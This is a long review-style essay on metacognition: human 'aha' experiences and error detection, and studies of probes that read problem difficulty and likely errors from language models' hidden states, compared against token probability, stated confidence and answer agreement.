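Solutions that come with a natural "aha" are more often correct than other solutions, but experimenters can also induce the feeling for ideas that may be false. In *Moment of (Perceived) Truth*, Webb, Laukkonen and colleagues had participants judge whether statements such as "Kangaroos keep growing until they die" were true, after first unscrambling a word ("kgraaoosn"). Participants were more likely to believe a statement after solving its anagram, especially if the solution came with an "aha", even though solving it gave them no evidence that the statement was true.

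Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, repeated this with claims that nobody can prove. One was "Free will is a powerful ____", where the missing word was an anagram of "illusion". In two samples of 1,500 people, some solved anagrams and others read the complete claims. In the first sample, people who solved anagrams rated claims 7.21 on average when they reported an "aha" and 6.35 when they did not, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true). The difference was nearly the same in the second sample.

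This is good evidence that having an "aha" and believing the claim go together, but weaker evidence that the "aha" caused the belief. The experimenters chose who got anagrams but not who had an "aha", and participants reported the "aha" only after rating the claim. Someone who already found a claim convincing may have been more willing to report an "aha".

Another experiment put ten seconds between solving the anagram and seeing the claim. The average rating fell from 6.94 to 5.98, about the same as when people rated claims before solving anything. Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that the feeling and the claim have to occur together. But the delay group also solved the anagram without the unfinished claim in front of them, which could have contributed to the drop.

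Experimenters can also produce an "aha" for a wrong answer. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) had 150 students study lists of related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solve anagrams. One anagram looked like a scrambled "gardener" but was really "endanger". Lures like this led to a wrong answer with an "aha" on 37% of trials, compared with 7% to 9% for other anagrams.

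Part of this gap arose because the lures produced more wrong answers overall. To correct for this, the share of failures that came with an "aha" can be calculated from the solution rates that Grimmer and colleagues report. It was about 44% for lures and roughly 15% to 27% for the other anagrams. The lures therefore made errors both more common and more likely to feel like discoveries. False insights felt only slightly weaker than correct ones, with average strengths of 5.8 and 6.1 out of 10, so the strength of a single "aha" would be a poor guide to whether it was false.

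The "aha" may itself be a judgment that people infer from cues. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, gave 377 students four puzzles, such as turning a triangle of coins upside down by moving three of them, and asked for the first move they considered. "Aha" ratings were highest when that move was already correct. The traditional account, in which the "aha" marks the moment a solver abandons a wrong approach and sees the problem in a new way, predicts the highest ratings after a false start. Some students, however, may have changed their approach before writing down a first move. Wiley and Miller suggest that people base the rating on how quickly the solution came and how pleased they were to find it.

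### Errors people register without reporting them

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025, *Moses illusions, fast and slow*). The answer alone cannot show whether they registered the mismatch at some level, so researchers look for traces of such errors in later ratings, brain activity and the speed of the next action.

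Ratings of the feeling of error are one kind of evidence that people register errors they do not report. In a mental arithmetic task that Ackerman and Thompson describe, people saw three numbers, such as 12, 21 and 30, and decided whether the middle one was the average of the other two. After answering, they reported a stronger feeling of error when they had been wrong. The same happened with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three problems with tempting wrong answers, including the bat-and-ball problem. The experimenters asked about the feeling after participants had submitted their wrong answers, and participants might not have mentioned it otherwise. It is unclear whether a feeling of error differs in kind from a weak feeling of rightness.

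The brain responds to many errors before a person could describe them. Within about a tenth of a second of a mistaken key press, scalp electrodes pick up a negative voltage change called the error-related negativity. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2001) studied it with a task in which people had to look away from a sudden stimulus. People sometimes glanced toward the stimulus first without realizing it. The error-related negativity was similar for noticed and unnoticed errors, while a later positive response was stronger for noticed ones.

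Other evidence ties even the early response to awareness. Charles and colleagues (2013) flashed numbers so briefly that people often failed to see them, and found the error-related negativity only when people had consciously seen the number. Some researchers also think the signal reflects competition between two possible responses rather than the detection of an error, so a fast signal after an error doesn't prove that the brain has identified the error.

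Logan and Crump (2010) provide a clearer example of people's behavior differing from their reports. Skilled typists typed words while a computer secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly. When asked, the typists largely went by the screen, taking the blame for inserted errors and credit for words the computer had corrected. But their typing slowed after real errors, even when the screen showed the right word, and did not slow after inserted errors.

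The typists slowed when the screen looked right and kept their pace when it looked wrong, so surprise at the screen cannot explain their slowing. Logan and Crump proposed that two processes detect errors, one that monitors the keystrokes and one that monitors the result on the screen. The typists' reports were inaccurate because they relied on the screen, even though accurate information from the keystrokes was shaping their typing at the same time.

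### Does a wrong answer come with doubt?

De Neys and colleagues (2013) looked for a similar split in reasoning. They compared the bat-and-ball problem, where the tempting answer of 10 cents is wrong, with a control problem that simple subtraction solves. A bat-and-ball version of the control would give the bat's price as $1.00, instead of $1.00 more than the ball's. People who gave the tempting wrong answer were less confident in it than in their answer to the control. De Neys takes this as a sign that they registered a conflict between their intuition and the logic of the problem, even though they did not correct the answer.

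One objection is that the control problem is simpler. It lacks the phrase "more than the ball", and people may feel less sure of any problem that contains a comparison. Experiments can rule this out by keeping the wording the same. For example, participants might read that a group contains 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, and that a randomly chosen member is an introvert who enjoys writing computer programs. The description suggests an engineer, but nearly everyone in the group is a lawyer. Swapping the two numbers removes the conflict and changes nothing else. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011) found that people who went with the stereotype were less confident when the numbers contradicted it.

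Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2012) objected that such lopsided numbers make the conflict unusually easy to notice. In their experiments, people who gave the stereotyped answer took longer on conflict problems only when the numbers were extreme. Travers, Rolison and Feeney (2016) tracked people's mouse movements as they chose among answers to problems like the bat-and-ball problem. People who chose the correct answer had often started toward the tempting one, but those who chose the tempting answer showed no tendency to move toward the correct one.

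The mouse movements are evidence against the idea that people who answer wrongly have also worked out the right answer. They may still feel a vaguer doubt, since someone can sense that 10 cents was too easy without having 5 cents in mind. Averages could also hide people who feel no doubt at all. Frey, Johnson and De Neys (2018) combined confidence and response times for each person and found that most people showed signs of detecting the conflict, but a minority consistently did not. The evidence suggests that many people who give biased answers feel some doubt, particularly when the conflict is strong, but it does not show that a drop in confidence would reliably indicate that a particular answer is wrong.

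### Blind insight

People might even know when they are right while being unable to do the task. In *Blind Insight*, Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014) looked for this in data from 450 students. The students had memorized strings of letters and were then told that the strings followed hidden rules. They sorted 60 or 64 new strings by whether they obeyed the rules, which half did, and rated their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%.

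Scott and colleagues selected 33 students who had done no better than chance over the first three quarters of the test. In the last quarter, they were still at chance overall, but their decisions were right 9 percentage points more often when they had some confidence than when they said they were guessing. This contradicts the standard theory, in which confidence depends on the same evidence as the decision. If that evidence cannot separate the two kinds of string, confidence cannot separate right decisions from wrong ones. The M-ratio is not useful here either, because calculating it would mean dividing by a d′ of about zero.

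The students' confident decisions were right 50% of the time, which is exactly chance, while their guesses were right only 42% of the time. Scott and colleagues suggest that some process registered errors after the students had answered and lowered their confidence. The results don't fit another possible explanation, that students sometimes pressed the wrong key by accident, noticed the slip, and reported no confidence. In that case, their confident decisions should have been at least as far above chance as the guesses were below it.

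The statistical evidence is weak. It comes from 33 people who each made only 15 or 16 decisions. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 3% of the time. The researchers first selected students based on the first half of the test, but that group did better than chance later in the test, so the researchers moved the cutoff to three quarters.

Finding no reliable ability in the last quarter also does not prove that those students had none, since the 95% interval for d′ ran from −0.29 to 0.18. A Bayesian analysis did favor zero ability, and simulations suggested that two known statistical artifacts would rarely produce the result. Even so, researchers need to confirm blind insight in a new sample, with the cutoff fixed in advance, before relying on it.

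### Three tests for any solver

These experiments suggest three tests that apply to language models as well as people. One varies how easy a problem seems while keeping the chance of success the same. For a model, a researcher could write each problem in familiar and unfamiliar wording and keep the pairs in which the model solves both versions equally often. If a probe predicts more failures for the unfamiliar versions, it is partly responding to the wording. The success rates need to match because otherwise the probe could be right to predict more failures. The most informative problems would be those that, like pronounceable anagrams, look easier but are harder.

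Another test compares an indirect measure with the solver's report in cases where the two could be expected to differ. Logan and Crump created such cases by changing what appeared on the screen. A researcher could change one number in a worked solution so that the final answer no longer follows, then compare a probe's reading with the model's stated confidence. Agreement on ordinary problems would be less informative, since both measures could just reflect how hard the problems are.

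The last test is whether detecting an error changes what the solver does. People who felt some doubt about the 10-cent answer still gave it, and those in the feeling-of-error experiments had no opportunity to revise. A fair test has to let the solver check its work, change its answer, ask for help or stop. It also has to change the signal, because a hard problem could cause both doubt and revision. Experimenters can change the signal in people only indirectly, through cues such as timing or familiarity, but they can steer a language model's hidden states and see whether it starts checking its work.

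## Reading difficulty from a model before it answers

By the time a language model has read a problem, its hidden states contain information about how hard the problem is. Probes can recover how difficult people find the problem and, less accurately, how often the model will solve it. Much of this information seems to concern the problem rather than the model, because a different model's hidden states often predict its success just as well.

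The approach goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath and colleagues gave a language model an extra output and trained it to estimate the probability that the model knows the answer to a question.

### Building and testing a probe

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model attempt 444 programming tasks once each. Every task came with automatic tests, and Di Cicco labeled each one by whether the model's attempt passed. The model solved 178 of them.

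Other researchers sample several attempts per problem and use the success rate as the label. If the true rate is s, an estimate from K attempts has a standard error of

√(s(1 − s) / K)

For a problem that the model solves half the time, the standard error of the measured success rate is about 22 percentage points with 5 attempts and 7 with 50. When these rates are used as labels, the noise lowers a probe's score even if the hidden states contain all the relevant information.

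Di Cicco then ran the model on each prompt without letting it answer, and saved the hidden state of the last token. Researchers usually read the prompt's final tokens because attention gives those tokens access to everything before them. Di Cicco trained the probe on 80% of the tasks, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits. Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training tasks, since picking the layer that does best on the test tasks would inflate the result. The average AUROC was 0.88.

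Prompt length alone, a simpler predictor, gave an AUROC of 0.66. When Di Cicco removed from the hidden states everything that a linear formula could predict from prompt length, the probe still scored 0.84. But length is only one property of the text. On tasks from the same benchmark, Lugoloobi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.91 for a probe on a small coding model and 0.86 for a baseline that just counts the words in each problem, giving rare words more weight. Di Cicco also cut off the model's answers at 1,024 tokens, so the probe may have predicted some failures by detecting which tasks need long programs.

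### What the label lets a probe show

A probe can only learn to predict the label it trains on, and researchers use "difficulty" for several different labels.

| Source of the label | What a successful probe shows |
|---|---|
| Students' results or expert ratings | The hidden states contain information about what people find hard |
| Other models' results | They contain information about what models in general find hard |
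| The model's own success rate | They contain information that predicts this model's success, whatever its source |
| One attempt by the model | The same, but chance also affects the label |

Human labels often come from item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that student i solves problem j is

P = sigmoid(θᵢ − bⱼ)

where θᵢ is the student's ability and bⱼ is the problem's difficulty. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance. Fitting the formula to many students' results puts all the problems on one scale, even if different students attempted different problems.

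Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict difficulty scores of this kind. They measured success with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match. The best probe reached 0.88 on problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for school students, and 0.81 on problems from the programming site Codeforces. The best correlation was only 0.58 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose difficulty labels came from other language models' results instead of people's.

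Lugoloobi and Russell concluded that models represent human difficulty much better than difficulty for models. Their comparison cannot establish this, because they tested the two kinds of difficulty on different problems. Grade-school problems may differ less in difficulty, which would make them harder to rank. The study also had no text-only baseline, so it does not show how much of the 0.88 a word count could have achieved.

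Model size made little difference. A model with 0.5 billion parameters gave a correlation of 0.84 on the AMC problems, close to the 0.88 from a model 140 times larger. In Lugoloobi and Russell's fitted curve, making a model ten times larger closed only about 10% of the remaining gap to a perfect correlation. Ranking competition problems by difficulty therefore seems to require a much less capable model than solving them does.

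Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mathematics test from 65% to 76%. During training, the probe for human difficulty stayed stable or improved, while the probe for the GSM8K labels got worse in many layers. The GSM8K labels measure difficulty for other models, so they may have become less relevant to this model as it improved. This pattern comes from a single training run of one model.

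Lugoloobi and Russell then used the difficulty direction to steer the same kind of model. Steering toward "easy" raised accuracy on problems of every predicted difficulty and shortened the answers. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a word fragment until it reached the length limit, while the steered model wrote code and found the right answer. The improvement may have come from breaking such loops rather than from changing the model's estimate of difficulty. Steering along random directions at the same strength would help separate these explanations.

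### Human difficulty and the model's own success rate

Lugoloobi and colleagues fixed the main problem with the earlier comparison by predicting both kinds of difficulty for the same AMC problems. They tested two mathematics models and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with low, medium and high settings for how long it reasons. The table shows the range of Spearman correlations across these models and settings.

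| Predictor | Human difficulty | Model's own success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.83–0.87 | 0.40–0.64 |
| Words in the problem | 0.72–0.74 | 0.25–0.47 |
| Length of the problem | 0.15 | 0.19–0.30 |
| Probe's lead over words | 0.09–0.15 | 0.15–0.19 |

Both the probes and the word count predicted human difficulty much better than the model's own success. The hidden states improved more on the word count's predictions when the target was the model's own success. Part of the gap between the two columns may also come from label noise, since the success rates for GPT-OSS-20B are based on only five attempts per problem.

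Difficulty for the model and difficulty for humans also differ in practice. At all three reasoning settings, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty scores did. The longer the model reasoned, the less the probe's predictions agreed with the human scores. The model still wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it could reliably solve them.

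### When the model reasons for longer

The probe makes its prediction before the model reasons, so more reasoning could make the prediction worse. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the probe's average AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 at the low reasoning setting to 0.64 at the high setting, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. They labeled each problem using the most common of five answers from the model.

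The two changes were measured on different sets of problems. The accuracy figures are for MATH, a large set of competition problems, while the AUROC is an average over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025, a harder competition.

| Problem set | Test problems | Accuracy, low to high | AUROC, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 86.6% to 92.0% | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90.0% to 94.4% | 0.77 to 0.68 |
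| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0% to 93.3% | 0.73 to 0.38 |
| Average of these three | | | 0.78 to 0.64 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 60.3% to 83.7% | 0.79 to 0.69 |

On MATH, the probe did not get worse. Most of the fall in the average comes from AIME, where the model failed only two of the 30 problems at the high setting, so the AUROC of 0.38 depends on where the probe ranked those two. Without AIME, the average falls from 0.81 to 0.77. AIME also explains why a nonlinear probe, with an average of 0.76 at the high setting, seemed to recover much of the loss. On the other two sets, it did worse than the linear probe.

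The AMC results are better evidence that longer reasoning can weaken the signal, because they come from nearly 3,000 problems. There, the correlation with the model's success rate also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40, but some of that fall may be an artifact. Suppose a model always solves a share s of the problems and never solves the rest. Even a predictor that ranks every solved problem above every unsolved one, with no ties, can then reach a Spearman correlation of only

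√(3s(1 − s))

The ceiling is about 0.85 when the model solves 60% of the problems and 0.64 when it solves 84%. Real success rates are less extreme, but the ceiling still tends to drop as a model fails fewer problems. AUROC has no such ceiling, so its fall on the AMC problems suggests the remaining failures really were harder to predict from the prompt.

### Controlling for topic, uncertainty and type of task

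A probe could also succeed by recognizing a problem's topic, if some topics are harder than others. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, tested this with DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems with difficulty ratings. They calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities agree after removing what other quantities can predict about each. The other quantities were the problem's topic, the prompt's length, and the entropy of the model's first token. Entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ over the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and is high when the model spreads its probability over many of them.

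| Model | Correlation with rated difficulty | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.29 |

Some of the signal remained in all three models after the controls, but very little in Qwen. Lee and colleagues applied the controls together, so the results do not show which mattered most. The probes also transferred imperfectly to MATH problems, where their correlations with rated difficulty were between 0.25 and 0.47.

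Lee and colleagues then looked for the parts of the model that produce the signal. Each layer's attention step consists of parallel units called heads. They kept one head's output at a time, set the others to zero, and compared how far that output moved along the probe's difficulty direction on hard and easy problems. In the last layer of Qwen, they picked out four heads that responded more to hard problems and four that responded more to easy ones. Amplifying the "hard" heads and weakening the "easy" ones raised the probe's average reading for problems of difficulty 5 from 5.0 to 6.3.

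This test was partly circular, because the researchers used the same probe to choose the heads and to measure the effect. When they used a different probe for each step, the results were mixed. In the DeepSeek model, adjusting the chosen heads to make problems look easier lowered the difficulty reading by 0.65, compared with 0.07 for random heads. In Qwen, adjusting the chosen heads lowered it by only 0.14, compared with 0.37 for random heads. The evidence that particular heads specialize in difficulty is therefore weak for Qwen, where the pattern had first looked clearest.

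Another way to stop a probe from relying on the type of problem is to test it on a type it has never seen. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* with eight kinds of planning question, such as which actions are possible in a given state and whether a goal is reachable. They used the results of several language models to estimate two difficulty scores for each question. They modeled the chance of success as the product of two sigmoids, one for each kind of difficulty, so strength in one skill cannot fully make up for weakness in the other.

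Huang and colleagues trained each probe on seven kinds of question and tested it on the eighth. They compared the probes with a baseline that used only surface features, such as the number of possible actions and the length of the plan. The table shows mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Predictor | 9-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 3.29 | 2.72 |
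| Hidden states with surface features removed | 3.37 | 3.60 |
| Surface features only | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Type of question only | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The hidden states beat the surface features for both models, but for the larger model, removing the surface features eliminated most of the probe's advantage. The results may also be slightly optimistic because Huang and colleagues chose the layer with the lowest error on the held-out questions. Eight kinds of question are also few for testing generalization. The results suggest that some information about difficulty carries over to new kinds of task, though the remaining errors are large.

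### Own prospects or general difficulty

These results have two possible explanations. A model's hidden states may reflect whether it has the knowledge and skill to solve the problem. Or they may reflect features of problems that textbooks and competitions treat as hard, without any information about the model's own abilities. The high correlations with human difficulty, even in very small models, favor the second explanation. The probes that predicted a model's failures better than human difficulty scores did are consistent with the first, but they could also have learned what is hard for language models in general.

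In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested the two interpretations more directly. They trained probes to predict one model's success either from its own hidden states or from those of another model given the same question. A model's own states should give better predictions if they contain private information about whether it will succeed, but on full test sets they mostly did not.

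This comparison could hide private information. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a signal that predicted one model's success would usually predict the other's too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also scored the probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. A model's own hidden states now had an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, on two sets of factual questions, but no advantage in mathematics.

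Scoring only disagreements favors a model's own hidden states, because any information the other model carries about its own success now predicts the opposite of this model's result. This makes the lack of an advantage in mathematics more striking. The difference between subjects makes sense, since whether a model remembers a fact depends on its particular training, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on the problem itself. Metcalfe and Wiebe similarly found that a group's results predicted a person's success better than that person's own judgments did.

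The evidence favors the view that probes detect general difficulty in mathematics, and it suggests that on factual questions they detect a small amount of information about the model itself. Ashuach and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and larger models could differ. Probes applied partway through an attempt are ambiguous in the same way, and *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) notes that few studies of them control for the problem's difficulty.

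### Choosing a model for each problem

Predictions made before the answer are already useful for routing, which means choosing which of several models should handle a problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each model and sent each problem to the model with the highest value of

p − λc

where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap model has an 80% chance and a cost of 0.1, and an expensive one has a 95% chance and a cost of 1. With λ = 0.1, the scores are 0.79 and 0.85, so the expensive model gets the problem. With λ = 0.2, they are 0.78 and 0.75, and the cheap model gets it.

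On MATH, the router matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at its high setting and cut the cost by about 70%, from $40.00 to $12.56. But most of this saving did not require a probe. The medium setting alone cost $11.78 and got 91.4% of the problems right, 0.7 percentage points less than the router. Better evidence that the probes helped comes from the router with less weight on cost, which reached 92.8% for $20.46. That is higher than any single model's accuracy, at about half the cost of the most accurate one.

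Routing does not require a model to have information about itself. Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, used an open model's hidden states to predict the success of closed models, whose hidden states they could not read. Their best predictor, a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.84 for GPT-5. These scores pool questions from ten benchmarks, so recognizing which benchmark a question came from may have helped. The method still outperformed routers that used only the text, averaging an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.80 for the best of them. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) reports that simple classifiers on one small model's hidden states can compete with more complex routers.

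The cost of an answer also varies from problem to problem, because a model may write far more on one than on another. In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model read each prompt and used its hidden states to predict the success and output length of larger reasoning models. Predicting length cut costs by 9% to 33% on eight of nine datasets, compared with a router that used the same success predictions but assumed a typical length for each model. On most of the mathematics and programming sets, harder problems also produced longer answers, so predicted success alone was nearly as useful for estimating cost. It was much less useful on factual questions, where the router needed a separate probe for length.

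## Testing whether the signal is more than output confidence

A difficulty signal is separate from output confidence only if it still predicts failure after researchers account for token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement among repeated answers. Studies usually account for only one or two of these. The best evidence for a separate signal comes from factual questions on which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Output confidence predicts these errors poorly, but probes detect many of them. In other settings, a probe's advantage can shrink or disappear when researchers measure output confidence better.

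### The nested comparison

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, 100 with high output confidence and 100 with low. A researcher tests two probes, and each flags 20 of the high-confidence answers and 80 of the low-confidence ones.

| Output confidence | Probe reading | Answers | Wrong answers with probe A | Wrong answers with probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No alarm | 80 | 8 | 2 |
| High | Alarm | 20 | 2 | 8 |
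| Low | No alarm | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Low | Alarm | 80 | 40 | 44 |

An overseer who already knows the output confidence learns nothing from probe A. Overall, 42% of the answers with an alarm are wrong, compared with 18% of the others, but this difference disappears among answers with the same confidence. With or without an alarm, 10% of the confident answers and 50% of the unsure ones are wrong. Output confidence alone has an AUROC of 0.74, which stays the same when probe A is added and rises to 0.80 when probe B is added.

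The most informative cases are the 20 confident answers that trigger an alarm. An overseer who checked only these would catch 8 of the 10 confident errors with probe B and 2 with probe A.

Real measures of confidence take many values, so researchers usually fit two regressions, one nested inside the other:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁T + b₂S + b₃G

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁T + b₂S + b₃G + b₄R

Here p is the probability of failure, T is token probability, S is stated confidence, G is agreement and R is the probe's reading. If the second formula predicts failures on new problems better than the first, the probe adds information. The probe must not be trained on the answers it scores. Lee and colleagues similarly controlled for the entropy of the model's first token.

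Even a real gain does not prove that the probe detects a different kind of information. Agreement among five answers is a noisy estimate of how consistently the model answers, so a probe that measured the same consistency more precisely would also improve the predictions.

### How the baseline changes the result

The measured quality of output confidence depends heavily on how researchers obtain it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when calculating its token probability.

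| Measure of confidence | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.57 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.76 |
| Stated confidence | 0.70 |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.72 would look far better than the first measure and worse than the second, although both measures use the same model's probabilities for the same answers. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the context clearly reversed which was better, token probability or stated confidence. Most of the difference came from the wording of the instruction. Asking only for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, brought the two measures almost level.

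The context also changed the average token score, from 0.15 after the bare question to 0.73 after the original prompt. An overseer who chose an alarm threshold in one context could not use it in the other.

Stated confidence has similar problems. When Kim and Kang gave the models correct answers to rate, the models were 11 percentage points more confident in the standard form of an answer than in an accepted alternative. The standard form was also closer to what the models usually wrote, so this gap resembles the effect of familiarity on people's confidence. The models were only about 6 points more confident in correct answers than in plausible wrong ones.

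Agreement among sampled answers can be a much stronger baseline than stated confidence or P(True), the model's judgment of its own answer. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,500 factual questions. Agreement among 16 answers had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.60 for P(True), both of which were nearly always close to certainty.

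Results that compare a probe only with stated confidence are hard to interpret. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes outperformed stated confidence in three domains, and that probes applied after the model had solved a problem were better calibrated than those applied before. The first result suggests that stated confidence leaves out some of the available information, but token probabilities or agreement among sampled answers might have recovered it too. The rating scale can also weaken the stated-confidence baseline. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) asked models for a whole number from 1 to 5, which forces many answers into ties.

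*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) gives an example of a probe's advantage shrinking as the baseline improves. Kirin studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same layers four times. On grade-school mathematics problems, a baseline using solution length and token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.731, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.797. Kirin later found a flaw in this test. If the correct number appeared before the final-answer line, the probe read the solution only up to that number's first appearance, so the cutoff depended on whether the model had found the answer.

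A better test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic puzzles, from attempts that had not yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probability. But on 1,164 further questions, token probability combined with simple features of the question did about as well as the probe. Adding the hidden states to that combination raised the AUROC by about 0.05, which could have been chance. When the baseline included agreement among several finished answers, the probe did not measurably help decide which answers to withhold. The probe could still save computation by making the extra attempts unnecessary.

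### When every answer is the same wrong answer

Agreement cannot identify an error that the model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave four models factual questions and sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. If all 15 meant the same as the original answer, the researchers called the error self-consistent. They then tested how well different methods separated each kind of error from correct answers. The ranges in the table cover four models and two sets of questions.

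| Method | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model judges its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Disagreement among samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The probes also did worse on self-consistent errors, but their performance fell much less than that of disagreement. These errors may matter more as models improve. In the model families that Tan and colleagues examined, larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

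The researchers did not combine the probe with the other methods, so this is not a complete nested comparison. They also did not hold agreement constant. Disagreement sometimes had an AUROC below 0.5, meaning that correct answers tended to have more disagreement than errors. A probe trained on these examples could have learned to treat consistency as a sign of error. But reversing the direction of the disagreement score would have given an AUROC of only 0.64, so this shortcut alone cannot explain the results.

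The information may not be unique to the model that made the error. Another model's hidden states often improved detection, and a larger model's could work better than the original's. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a probe on its own hidden states reached 0.83, while a probe on Llama-3.1-70B's hidden states, given the same question and answer, reached 0.87. Different models tend to make different self-consistent errors, so a second model often encodes knowledge that is missing from the first.

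### First-order and second-order confidence

Psychologists have asked how a person can commit to an answer and then realize it is wrong. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, compare several explanations using a simple choice, such as whether something is moving left or right. The person receives noisy evidence X, which is positive on average for rightward movement and negative on average for leftward movement. They answer "right" if X is above zero.

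In a first-order account, confidence comes from the same evidence as the choice. If the evidence averages +1 for rightward movement and −1 for leftward movement, has noise with standard deviation σ, and both directions are equally common, then

confidence = sigmoid(2|X| / σ²)

This can never fall below 50%. Any evidence that favored the other answer would have changed the choice as well.

In a second-order account, confidence comes from the choice itself and a separate but related sample of evidence. Suppose σ is 1 and the evidence used for the choice is +0.3. The person answers "right", and a first-order account gives 65% confidence. Now suppose a second sample, with independent noise, is −1.5. That sample alone would put the chance of rightward movement at about 5%. But the person's choices are correct 84% of the time, so the answer "right" is also evidence of rightward movement. It raises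 the estimate to 21%, and the person can conclude that the answer was probably wrong.

A system can also detect errors without being second-order. In Fleming and Daw's postdecisional account, a person keeps adding new evidence to the original evidence after choosing. In both the postdecisional and second-order accounts, error detection depends on information that did not determine the choice. Such information can also push the M-ratio above 1, which means that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better than task performance would predict.

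On a first-order account, a language model's stated confidence simply reflects the token probabilities that produced its answer. With only two options, its confidence in the one it chose could not fall below 50%. On an open question, its most likely answer may have a probability of 20%, so a first-order system could correctly report that it is probably wrong, but it could not rate a different answer as more likely. A model that picks tokens at random might also detect that it had picked an unlikely one, so the cleanest tests have the model always choose the most likely token.

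### Where a stated rating comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) tested two hypotheses about when a model works out its confidence. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model evaluates its answer only when asked for a rating. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, it evaluates the answer automatically, stores the result and retrieves it when asked.

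The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and instructions to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with a colon, and the model then wrote its rating. A token's hidden state can draw only on earlier text, so the hidden state at the line break could not reflect the request for a rating. However, the prompt began by announcing a question and an earlier answer, which may have hinted at an evaluation.

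The researchers intervened at the line break in several ways.

| Experiment | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Add or subtract the difference between high- and low-confidence hidden states | Ratings rose or fell, most strongly in layers 21–25 |
| Patching | Remove information about the answer, then restore the original hidden state at the line break | At layer 25, this recovered 24% of the lost confidence |
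| Ablation | Replace the hidden state with an average | Ratings were partly disrupted, most strongly at layer 25 |
| Swap | Insert the hidden state from a question with a different rating | Ratings moved toward the other question's rating, most strongly at layer 26 |
| Attention blocking | Prevent the line break from drawing on the answer | About 20% of ratings changed, with the strongest effect in layers 22–28 |

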